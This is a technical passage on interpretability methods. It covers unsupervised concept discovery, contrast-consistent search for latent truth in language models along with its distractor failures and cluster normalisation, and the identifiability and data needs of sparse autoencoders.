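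Selecting neurons is another way to define a concept. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, found that inputs with similar patterns of active and inactive neurons tend to share a concept. Their method selects a principal subset of neurons, uses the states of those neurons to define a "relaxed decision region", and outputs a group of inputs rather than a direction.

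Selecting more neurons makes the region more specific. If each neuron is active on half of the inputs, independently of the others, then about 1,250 of 1.28 million images match a given pattern of ten neurons, but one or two match a pattern of 20. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for SAE latents, where one latent may cover several unrelated concepts, while the pattern across all latents may be too specific.

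### Ranking directions by their effect on the output

A direction can vary a lot without affecting what the network does. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, therefore find directions by variance but rank them by their effect on the output. They use singular value decomposition (SVD), which works like PCA except that it doesn't require subtracting the mean. For each singular vector u, the score is the average over inputs of

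(u·x)(u·∇f),

where x is the activation and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to it. The score is large if activations extend far along u and small movements along u also change the output.

Positive and negative values can cancel in this average. If u·x is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and u·∇f is always 3, the score is zero even though the direction changes the output by 6 between the two halves. For classifiers, Graziani and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the difference between the average for one class and the average for all other classes, then dividing it by the standard deviation.

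The gradient can also be small when a concept has had a large effect. The gradient of a predicted probability p with respect to the class's raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A concept that raises the probability to nearly 1 could therefore receive a lower gradient-based score than one that leaves it near 0.5.

Variance still determines which directions are available to rank. If two perpendicular concepts have equal variance, SVD may return two mixtures of them, and no ranking can separate the mixtures. So Graziani and colleagues cluster the inputs with the highest values along each chosen direction and use the clusters' averages as new concept vectors. In one case this split a direction that responded to both police vans and dogs into one vector for the van's markings and another for dog fur.

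In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the top directions matter by covering the parts of images where each concept was strongest. Covering the top concept worsened predictions on most images in about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and covering the top five did so in 962. But if each concept takes up a fifth of an image, covering five could hide anything from a fifth of the image to all of it. We would need to compare these results with the effect of covering random regions of the same total area before attributing the worse predictions to the concepts.

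Schrodi and colleagues instead use the output in a classifier that must predict from discovered concepts. They used NMF to find 3,000 concept vectors for ImageNet and measured the cosine similarity between each image's activation and every vector. The classifier subtracts a learned offset for each concept from these similarities, then keeps the highest values for each image and sets the others to zero. A linear layer then predicts the class. Training needs class labels but no concept labels.

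With an average of 42 concepts per image, accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 79.8% using all 3,000 and 80.9% for the original network. Accuracy also fell only slightly on bird species (0.2 percentage points, keeping about a third of the concepts) and on types of scene (1.2 points, keeping 9%). Accuracy rose with both the number of concepts kept per image and the total number available. A large set of candidates can therefore be useful even if only a few apply to each input.

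High accuracy alone would not show that the concepts are real, because the similarities to 3,000 random directions would almost certainly contain all the information about a 2,048-coordinate activation except its length. Accuracy is informative here because the number of active concepts per image is limited. When Schrodi and colleagues tested random concepts, accuracy dropped quickly as they kept fewer per image, whereas it stayed high with the discovered concepts.

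### Encoding and decoding directions

Adding a concept to an activation and measuring it may require different directions. Suppose each activation is

x = αs + βu,

where α is the strength of the concept, s = (1, 0) is its direction and β is the strength of unrelated noise along u = (1, 1). The activation is then (α + β, β). The encoding direction is s, because increasing α moves the activation along s. But the dot product with s gives α + β, which includes the noise. The decoding direction w = (1, −1) removes it, since w·x = α.

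The second coordinate contains only β, so it is irrelevant to the concept, and a filter that scores features by how they differ between groups would drop it. But without it, w could not cancel the noise in the first coordinate. If α differs by 2 between two equal groups and β is normal with a standard deviation of 3, the best cut on the first coordinate alone is right 63% of the time, while a cut that uses both coordinates can be right every time. Dropping irrelevant features is safe when their noise is independent of the noise in the relevant features, but activations may well violate this condition.

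Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions without concept labels. Each concept has a detector that outputs a number near 1 when w·x is above a learned threshold and near 0 when it is below. Training encourages each patch to activate only a few detectors and includes terms to prevent empty clusters or a single cluster that contains everything. The method estimates the encoding direction from how the activations vary with w·x among patches where the concept is present.

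The next step, uncertainty region alignment, uses the network's weights. It moves every patch of an image to a point where each detector is exactly at its decision boundary, and trains the detectors so that the network's class prediction there is as uncertain as possible. A confident prediction at that point would depend on information that the detectors had missed. The patches can move in any direction in the unconstrained version, but only along the encoding directions in the constrained version.

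### Comparing variance, clusters and effect on the output

Doumanoglou and colleagues' experiments let us compare the three grounds on the same networks. In the table, average precision measures how well a direction ranks patches that contain its matched concept above those that don't, with 1 being perfect. Each distinct matched concept also gets a score, which is the overlap between its labelled area and the area its best detector picks out, as a fraction of their combined area. Diversity is the sum of these scores. Each cell gives average precision, then diversity.

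| Method | ResNet18, 448 directions | EfficientNet, 1,120 directions | ResNet50, 1,792 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.16, 5.6 | 0.19, 2.7 | 0.10, 3.6 |
| NMF | 0.43, 18.2 | not applicable | 0.30, 19.0 |
| Clustering only | 0.52, 29.0 | 0.38, 16.0 | 0.32, 30.8 |
| Clustering and output, unconstrained | 0.53, 32.1 | 0.39, 16.5 | 0.40, 34.2 |
| Clustering and output, constrained | 0.49, 31.3 | 0.39, 16.4 | 0.44, 36.7 |

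Most of the improvement over PCA came from clustering. Adding the network's output made little difference to average precision on ResNet18 and EfficientNet, but helped more on ResNet50. It increased diversity on all three, though only slightly on EfficientNet.

The comparison isn't completely fair to PCA. On ResNet18, a typical PCA detector was active on about 2% of patches and a typical NMF detector on 0.4%, because their thresholds were set differently. This difference affects diversity and concept matching more directly than average precision. The constrained version also adds a training term that keeps each decoding direction perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding directions, so the last two rows differ in more than their output.

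Doumanoglou and colleagues found that the interpretability of directions was "somewhat negatively correlated with influence", which suggests that a direction's effect on the output is not a reliable guide to concepts. On ResNet18, PCA's directions had the greatest average effect on the class predictions and were the hardest to interpret. The researchers suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts can affect many classes, while a purer direction affects only a few and so has a lower average effect. VGG16 was an exception, where the directions from their own method had the greatest effect.

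### Concepts the network encodes but does not use

A concept can be clearly present in the activations but barely affect the output. Vielhaben and colleagues clustered ResNet50's activations on pictures of police vans and then estimated how much each concept contributed to the classification. The average contribution was 5.4 for the vans' markings and windows, 3.1 for the emergency lights, and 0.02 for the sky and other background. Clustering found the background because it formed a coherent group, but a method that kept only the concepts with the greatest effect would have dropped it.

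Clustering may often find directions that match a concept but have no significant effect on the network's predictions. On EfficientNet, clustering that didn't use the network's output produced 1,120 directions, and on average 74% of the patches a detector picked out contained its matched concept. But only 93 of the encoding directions had a statistically significant effect on any class.

The network may have used some of the other 1,027 directions too. With the constrained version, 673 directions had a significant effect, and the detectors' average precision in picking out patches stayed at 74%. Some of the original directions may have seemed unused because their encoding directions were inaccurate or their effects were too small for the test to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept.

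Whether unused concepts matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. An analyst can ignore the sky when explaining why a classifier recognised a police van, but not when finding out what information the network contains, because another classifier trained on the same activations might use the sky.

In a language model, ranking concepts by their effect on the next token alone would miss those that only affect later tokens. For example, a character's name may have a large effect in the next paragraph but none on the next token. Measuring the effect on later tokens as well would help, but an analyst would still have to choose which texts and outputs to examine, and would miss any concept that has no effect on those outputs.

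## When an unsupervised probe finds the wrong concept

Clustering and PCA return whatever structure the activations have. To find one particular concept without labels, a researcher has to describe it in some other way. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with the concept of truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A language model may repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and people may not know the right answers. So they replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

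### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works on yes-no questions in four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one half of this contrast pair is true. Run both halves through the model and record the last token's activations, x⁺ for yes and x⁻ for no.
2. Subtract the average of all the x⁺ from each x⁺, and the average of all the x⁻ from each x⁻. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference between the halves would be the word at the end.
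3. Train a probe p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where θ is a direction of length d, b is an offset and σ turns any number into a probability.
4. Answer yes if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

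The loss does not determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which is a small use of labels. Building the pairs also takes human judgement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

The original experiments covered six models and ten datasets, most with 600 training questions and 400 test questions. One model had trained on nine of the datasets, so the averages exclude it. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after an adjustment to make both answers equally common) and 83.7% for a supervised probe. PCA on the differences x⁺ − x⁻ reached 70.1% without using the consistency rule. Most of CCS's accuracy may therefore have come from the contrast pairs.

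### Arbitrary answers in many dimensions

A probe with d weights and an offset has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and n pairs contain 2n activations. Suppose that, before normalisation, these activations are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. If 2n is at most d + 1, the equations θ·x + b = t can be solved for any target values t. In a plane, for example, a straight line can split three points in general position in every possible way, but not four.

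We can produce any set of answers by choosing a target of 10 for the half of each pair that we want to call true and −10 for the other half. The probabilities are then 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the loss is about 0.000000002.

With d = 4,096, this works for up to 2,048 pairs. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 600 questions, and some probe has a loss close to zero on each of them, so a low training loss is no evidence that the probe has found truth or any other concept.

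Centring the activations hardly changes this. The centred x⁺ add up to zero, as do the centred x⁻, so no probe can confidently answer yes to every question or no to every question, but every other set of answers is still possible. To answer yes to k of the n questions, we can set b = 0 and give x⁺ a target proportional to n − k for those questions and to −k for the rest, with the opposite targets for x⁻. These targets add up to zero, as centring requires, and we can make them as large as we like.

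More data solves the problem, but slightly more than 2,048 pairs is not enough. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how to count the ways a flat boundary can split points in general position. For random points with d = 4,096, his formula implies that a probe can fit about 98% of random labellings at 4,000 pairs, but only about 1% at 4,200. With many more than 4,200 pairs, a near-zero loss would have to reflect real structure in the activations.

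Regularisation, such as a penalty on the length of θ, can help when there are fewer pairs. A probe with a short θ can only be confident if the activations are far from its boundary, so the penalty favours labellings with a wide margin. Suppose every coordinate has independent noise of variance 1, and the true and false halves are 4 noise standard deviations apart along one direction. The table gives rough estimates of the widest margin a probe can achieve over all the training activations, in noise standard deviations.

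| Pairs (d = 4,096) | Margin for arbitrary answers | Margin for the real concept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 600 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With 100 pairs, the real concept has only a 9% advantage, which other influences on training could easily outweigh. With 1,500 pairs, the advantage doubles.

CCS did much better in practice than this argument might suggest. In their main runs, Burns and colleagues trained on about nine wordings of each question, or roughly 5,400 pairs, though rewordings of one question aren't independent. Accuracy was often still good when they trained on much smaller samples with a single wording, whereas a probe that had fitted arbitrary answers would be right on about half of new questions. High dimension allows CCS to find a meaningless solution, but training seems to favour meaningful directions.

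### The pull towards prominent directions

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) traced this preference mainly to the confidence loss. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each loss term removed in turn, using five datasets where CCS was reliable. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone.

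They also tested whether the confidence loss matters only because it rules out the solution in which every probability is 0.5. To do this, they fixed the length of θ and removed all directions in which the training activations did not vary. The consistency loss alone still gave only 58% to 74%.

The reason may be that many directions are perfectly consistent. With b = 0, perfect consistency requires θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0 for each pair, which gives n − 1 separate conditions after centring. With 600 pairs and d = 4,096, the directions that satisfy them all form a 3,497-dimensional space. The consistency loss is zero for all these directions, but the confidence loss is lower for those along which the activations have large values. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with PC1.

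CCS therefore works well when truth is one of the most prominent differences between the halves. At the answer token, the first principal component of the differences classified statements with 94% to 100% accuracy on four of Schouten and Bloem's datasets. At the full stop after the answer, its accuracy on three of those datasets was only 51% to 56%, while the second or fourth component reached 92% to 97%. The activations still encoded truth in an easily readable form, but something else varied more. Removing the first component before the search would help at the full stop but would remove the information about truth at the answer token.

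Results also depended on the random start. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 30 CCS runs at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90%. Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that has no random start. It looks for directions v of length 1 that make

Σ (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

as negative as possible, because the product is negative when the two halves lie on opposite sides of zero. The calculation returns a ranked list of directions at right angles to one another, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures the strength of the contrast. One eigenvalue much larger than the rest suggests that the pairs isolate a single concept. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, the eigenvalues were closer together.

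One of these was COPA, a task of choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values along this direction and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

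The COPA probe found a real concept that differed between the two halves of each pair, so more examples of the same kind would not have helped.

### Distractor experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of words, a probe can return h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero whatever h is.

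A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain, showing that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent these solutions or that training would find them. When 2n is at most d + 1, the separability argument shows that a linear probe can represent them on the training questions. Farquhar and colleagues added distractors to the data to investigate whether training finds such solutions.

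"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS, PCA and k-means on the language models T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL and Chinchilla-70B, with 50 random seeds for each method. In one experiment, a randomly chosen half of the film review prompts had "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at identifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word. The results of CCS varied with the random seed, and many of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

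A more realistic distractor was the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took about five for T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions.

Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may detect only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her beliefs. Either way, the probes have learned something other than the review's sentiment.

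In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topic of a text, and she deliberately answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. She gave no opinion on the question itself. Nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies, while PCA and k-means remained accurate. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment on three other models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, and CCS remained accurate too. They also found a weaker effect from Alice's explicit opinion, so how much a distractor affects a probe seems to depend on the model.

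Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations still contained the intended concept. But nothing in an unsupervised method's objective favored that concept over others.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues use interactions between concepts to explain why "Banana" can mislead a method that compares the two halves of a pair, even though the word is the same in both. Some evidence suggests that language models have separate directions for combinations of concepts, such as whether exactly one of two concepts is present. Subtracting one half from the other cancels the word "Banana" but not its combination with the answer.

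A small example makes this clearer. Suppose an activation has four coordinates:

- answer: 1 for yes and −1 for no
- truth: 1 for true and −1 for false
- word: 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed"
- answer × word: the product of the answer and word coordinates

The table lists x⁺ − x⁻ for the four kinds of question, before and after subtracting the average over all questions or over questions with the same word.

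| Question | x⁺ − x⁻ | Minus the overall average | Minus the average for the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, correct answer yes | (2, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Banana, correct answer no | (2, −2, 0, 2) | (0, −2, 0, 2) | (0, −2, 0, 0) |
| Shed, correct answer yes | (2, 2, 0, −2) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Shed, correct answer no | (2, −2, 0, −2) | (0, −2, 0, −2) | (0, −2, 0, 0) |

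Ordinary centring removes the answer coordinate but leaves two contrasts, truth and answer × word. Both satisfy the CCS loss equally well, so the probe will classify the words if the model represents answer × word more strongly. Truth is the answer multiplied by the correct answer, so it has the same form as answer × word, and no rule requiring opposite values for the two halves of a pair can distinguish them.

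Averages within each word remove the distractor, but the researcher doesn't know which distractors are present. Cluster normalisation tries to find them. It averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels truth because one half is true and the other false. In the example, only the word coordinate remains. It then clusters these averages and normalises the activations within each cluster c:

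(x⁺ − μ⁺) / σ⁺ and (x⁻ − μ⁻) / σ⁻,

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the yes halves in cluster c, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are those of the no halves. After this, any unsupervised probe can use the result.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, using 70% of the data for training. They normalised the test data in the ordinary way, because a useful probe should also work on pairs outside the original clusters. The table gives average accuracy.

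| Data | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with random words | PCA on differences | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | PCA on differences | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Factual claims, no distractor | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
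| Factual claims, no distractor | PCA on differences | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation closed about 59% of the gap between CCS and logistic regression when the prompts contained random words, and 72% when they contained Alice's opinion. It made almost no difference to PCA on the data with Alice's opinion. Results on five other models also improved when the prompts contained random words.

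The method assumes that the clusters don't follow the correct answer. This could easily be false, because the average of a pair may well contain information about that answer. Both halves of a pair about a film include the same review, so the averages could form one cluster of positive reviews and another of negative ones. In the first cluster, the half that ends in "positive" would always be true, so normalisation would remove the information about truth as well. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs more investigation. Accuracy rose on the film reviews, so their clusters can't have followed sentiment very closely.

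Small clusters carry a similar risk. The experiments allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If both answers are equally common and independent of the clusters, all five pairs in such a cluster have the same correct answer 1 time in 16. Normalisation then removes truth from that cluster too.

The clustering also measures distances over all coordinates, so it can miss a distractor because of large directions and accumulated noise. Cluster normalisation does not remove a direction for truth × word if the model has one. A probe along that direction would be right about every question with one word and wrong about every question with the other.

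Cluster normalisation was not designed to separate what a model represents as true from what it attributes to a character. On the factual claims, changing the prompt to ask for a careful professor's answers raised PCA's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without cluster normalisation. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with every prompt, so the information was always available, but its prominence depended on the wording.

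### What a few labels add

Researchers can use labels to train a probe from scratch or to choose between directions that an unsupervised method has already found. Choosing between existing directions requires far fewer labels.

In the earlier example of two equal groups 4 noise standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible probe is right 98% of the time. If we estimate the probe's direction from the difference between the labelled groups' averages, its accuracy on new data is about 58% with 10 labels, 72% with 100 and 92% with 1,000.

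Suppose an unsupervised method has returned a probe that is right 80% of the time once we know which side means "true". Labels for five randomly chosen examples identify that side correctly about 94% of the time. In the COPA example, about 60 labelled questions would usually be enough to prefer the direction that was right 70% of the time to the one that was right 53% of the time. Sixty labels become less reliable as the number of candidate directions grows, because some wrong directions will match them by chance.

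These figures assume that labels for the task itself exist. For tasks beyond human ability, a researcher may have labels only for an easier task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using these easier labels. One method trained a supervised probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder task. Another added this supervised loss to the CCS loss on unlabelled examples of the harder task. A third combined 128 or 256 random directions or principal components, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy task. Probes and prompts with access to the correct labels served as an upper limit.

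In one set of tests, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options, one of which, chosen at random, also had a distractor. When the distractor was a character's agreement with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think this is because agreement is more prominent in the activations.

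Another test used political statements with two labels each, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, every method except the combinations of principal components matched the political leaning labels better. This included the probe trained on number comparisons and the mixture of supervised and CCS losses, so labels from an easier task did not guarantee that a probe would ignore a more prominent concept.

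They were more useful when one answer was rare. In a test on computer commands, at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, and the task was to rank safe commands above malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons had a ROC AUC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same probe reached only 0.67.

Unbalanced data also affected CCS in a way that centring only partly explains. If every solution in the training set is correct, the "yes" half of every pair is true, so centring should remove truth along with the word "yes". CCS and PCA did get significantly worse in this case. When every solution was incorrect, centring should have caused the same problem, but both methods performed as well as on balanced data or better.

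Some recent results for unsupervised methods are much more favourable. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching or exceeding human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. Its method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers. This method avoided the distractor in a test on uncivil comments, where most other methods failed, but not in the test on political statements.

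The two sets of results can both be correct, because a method can work well on data where the intended concept is the most prominent one and fail elsewhere. Without labels, a researcher can't easily tell which kind of data they have. Canavan and colleagues concluded that no technique they tested worked reliably with prominent distractors, unbalanced training data or questions without a definite answer, and that combining techniques only partly reduced these problems.

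## How much data a sparse dictionary needs, and whether it can be recovered

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once, so it can find concepts other than the most prominent one. It has to solve two problems of very different difficulty. The first is to identify which few directions make up a given activation when the directions are already known. The second is to learn the directions from activations that mix them.

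### Reading an activation when the directions are known

Suppose we know the dictionary D, which has m directions in d dimensions, and an activation x = Dz with at most k active latents. If m is larger than d, there are more unknowns than equations, and many codes z give the same x. Limiting the number of active latents can leave only one such code. For example, take three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, or about 1.41 times the third. Both codes are allowed if k = 2, but only the second is allowed if k = 1.

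More generally, if two codes with k active latents each gave the same activation, their difference v would have at most 2k nonzero entries and Dv would be zero. The code is therefore unique if D never maps such a nonzero v to zero. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that also limits the effect of noise. It requires

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries, where δ is below 1. The smaller δ is, the closer any 2k of the directions are to being perpendicular.

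Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability if d is at least a constant times k log(m/k). This is a standard result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For k = 64 and m = 65,536, k log(m/k) is about 440, so Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 coordinates are enough if the constant is below about 5. Doubling the number of latents would add only 44, because the bound grows only logarithmically with m. A dictionary much wider than d is therefore not a problem in itself.

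Learned directions can overlap more than random ones, however. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured the overlap in a top-k SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 40, trained on Pythia-160M. They took sets of 80 directions that were likely to interfere with one another, computed the matrix of dot products within each set, and averaged the squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. Perpendicular directions would score 0, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.10. The SAE scored 0.18. A second SAE that also allowed negative strengths scored the same, and penalizing overlap during training lowered the second SAE's score to 0.11.

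The encoder can also fail to find the right code even if the dictionary is good. It computes all the strengths in one step, while the usual algorithms for sparse recovery revise their answer over many steps. Nelson and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions. SAEs with negative strengths learned similar dictionaries in separate runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between matched directions. But only about 26 of the 40 latents their encoders activated per input matched between runs. When an algorithm chose latents one at a time from the same dictionaries, about 38 matched. With the overlap penalty and a five-step encoder, nearly all 40 matched.

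On Pythia's activations, neither the one-at-a-time algorithm nor the five-step encoder improved agreement between runs. The five-step encoder did reduce the reconstruction error, so the runs probably didn't disagree because of a lack of flexibility.

### Learning the directions

Five million tokens seem like enough data for the average latent in a dictionary of width 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B, but they contain few examples of rare concepts. The decoder contains about 151 million numbers, and five million tokens supply 11.5 billion activation entries, or 76 for each number. With k = 64, the average latent is active on one token in 1,024, or about 4,900 times in the sample. A concept present in one token per million would appear only 5 times, compared with 500 times in 500 million tokens.

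Five examples are too few even if we know which tokens contain the concept. Suppose all other variation in the activations is independent noise with the same standard deviation in each of the 2,304 coordinates, and the concept adds a vector 10 standard deviations long. Averaging n examples leaves an error about √(2,304/n) standard deviations long. With five examples, the error is about 21 standard deviations long, twice the length of the concept's vector, and the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.42 with the true one. With 500 examples, the similarity is 0.98. An SAE also has to find the examples, and representing this concept would improve the reconstruction of only one token in a million.

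Rare concepts also compete for space in the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sparse combination of M true directions, more than the m that the dictionary can hold. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs that contain concept i, and T(m) the sum of these fractions over all but the m most common concepts. Under conditions on how concepts vary and occur together, they proved that a dictionary of m latents with close to the lowest possible loss recovers every concept for which

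pᵢ ≥ C T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. A concept has to be common compared with the total of everything that doesn't fit.

If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i², the number of concepts guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m, where m is the number of latents. For 65,536 latents, that is 256 times an unknown constant. Simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of concepts than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose. But the theorem uses the average loss over the whole distribution, so a limited training sample is an additional obstacle.

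### When theory guarantees recovery

Even unlimited data would not settle the directions if several dictionaries could explain the data equally well. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, worked out conditions that rule this out. They model a set of activations as X = HV, where each row of V is one of n concept directions and H contains their strengths, none of them negative. They proved that the directions are identifiable if:

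- each activation contains no more than a small, fixed number of concepts
- concepts are reasonably strong, on average, when they are present
- for any two concepts, the fraction of activations with the first that also contain the second is far below 1/√n
- every pair of directions is almost perpendicular

There must also be at least as many activations as concepts. "Identifiable" here means that any other solution meeting the conditions has nearly the same directions or splits some of them into parts.

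The limit on co-occurrence, 1/√n, is strict. With 65,536 concepts it is about 0.4%, and any concept that implies another exceeds it. For example, 100% of sentences that mention a dog also mention an animal. In simulations with 256 concepts, where the limit is about 6%, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that limit.

Training still has to find the directions, and Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their algorithm finds them. The full algorithm adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. The proof assumes random concept directions, suitable offsets, a very wide dictionary and concepts of roughly similar frequency. If each latent is active on 1% of inputs and three equally strong concepts make up each activation, the proof requires about a million latents per concept. A few per concept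 were enough in the simulations, where the latents could influence one another during training.

The requirement on frequency mattered more in practice. When half of the simulated concepts were less than 0.3 times as common as the others, recovery fell significantly. With different target frequencies for different groups of latents, the algorithm recovered a fair number of the rarer concepts even below a ratio of 0.1. In text, a concept found in one token per million is 10,000 times rarer than one found in one token per hundred.

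Nelson and colleagues studied agreement between runs instead of recovery of a true dictionary. They proved that if two SAEs have low reconstruction error on almost every input, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The theorem requires little overlap among the latents active on any two inputs, activation strengths that vary enough, and enough different combinations of latents that no two always occur together. In Pythia-160M, the top-k SAE's error was 0.17 on activations scaled to length 1, so the theorem allows considerable disagreement.

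They also proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents activate on a given input, because for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents.

Peng and colleagues obtained a stronger uniqueness result by assuming more. If K concepts make up each activation exactly and every possible set of K concepts occurs at enough different strengths, no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs. But real text cannot contain every set of concepts, because there are about 10²¹⁹ ways to choose 64 concepts from 65,536, and many are contradictory, such as a text being entirely in French and entirely in German.

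Real activations meet the sample-size requirement, since even five million tokens far outnumber 65,536 concepts. We can't say whether they meet the sparsity requirement, because the designers of a top-k SAE choose k, and it may not match the number of concepts an activation contains.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must meet, without making assumptions about where the data came from. Suppose latent 1 has an average strength of 1 and is sometimes off, but never falls below 0.5 when latent 2 is off. The paper's conditions then imply that the two latents' directions can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.5. If they were more closely aligned, a small change to the dictionary would reduce the loss.

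Dorrell found that real SAEs met his conditions on their training data but increasingly failed to meet them on data less like it. The conditions can therefore help check whether a dictionary suits a new set of texts. Meeting them shows that the latents fit the data well under the SAE's objective, but not that the language model uses those directions.

### Training again from a different random start

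We can test whether training gives a unique answer by repeating it from different initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for top-k SAEs, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

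The sharing rate was 42% for an MLP in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and eight billion training tokens, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents. Standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had higher rates, partly because of how top-k SAEs divide up PC1.

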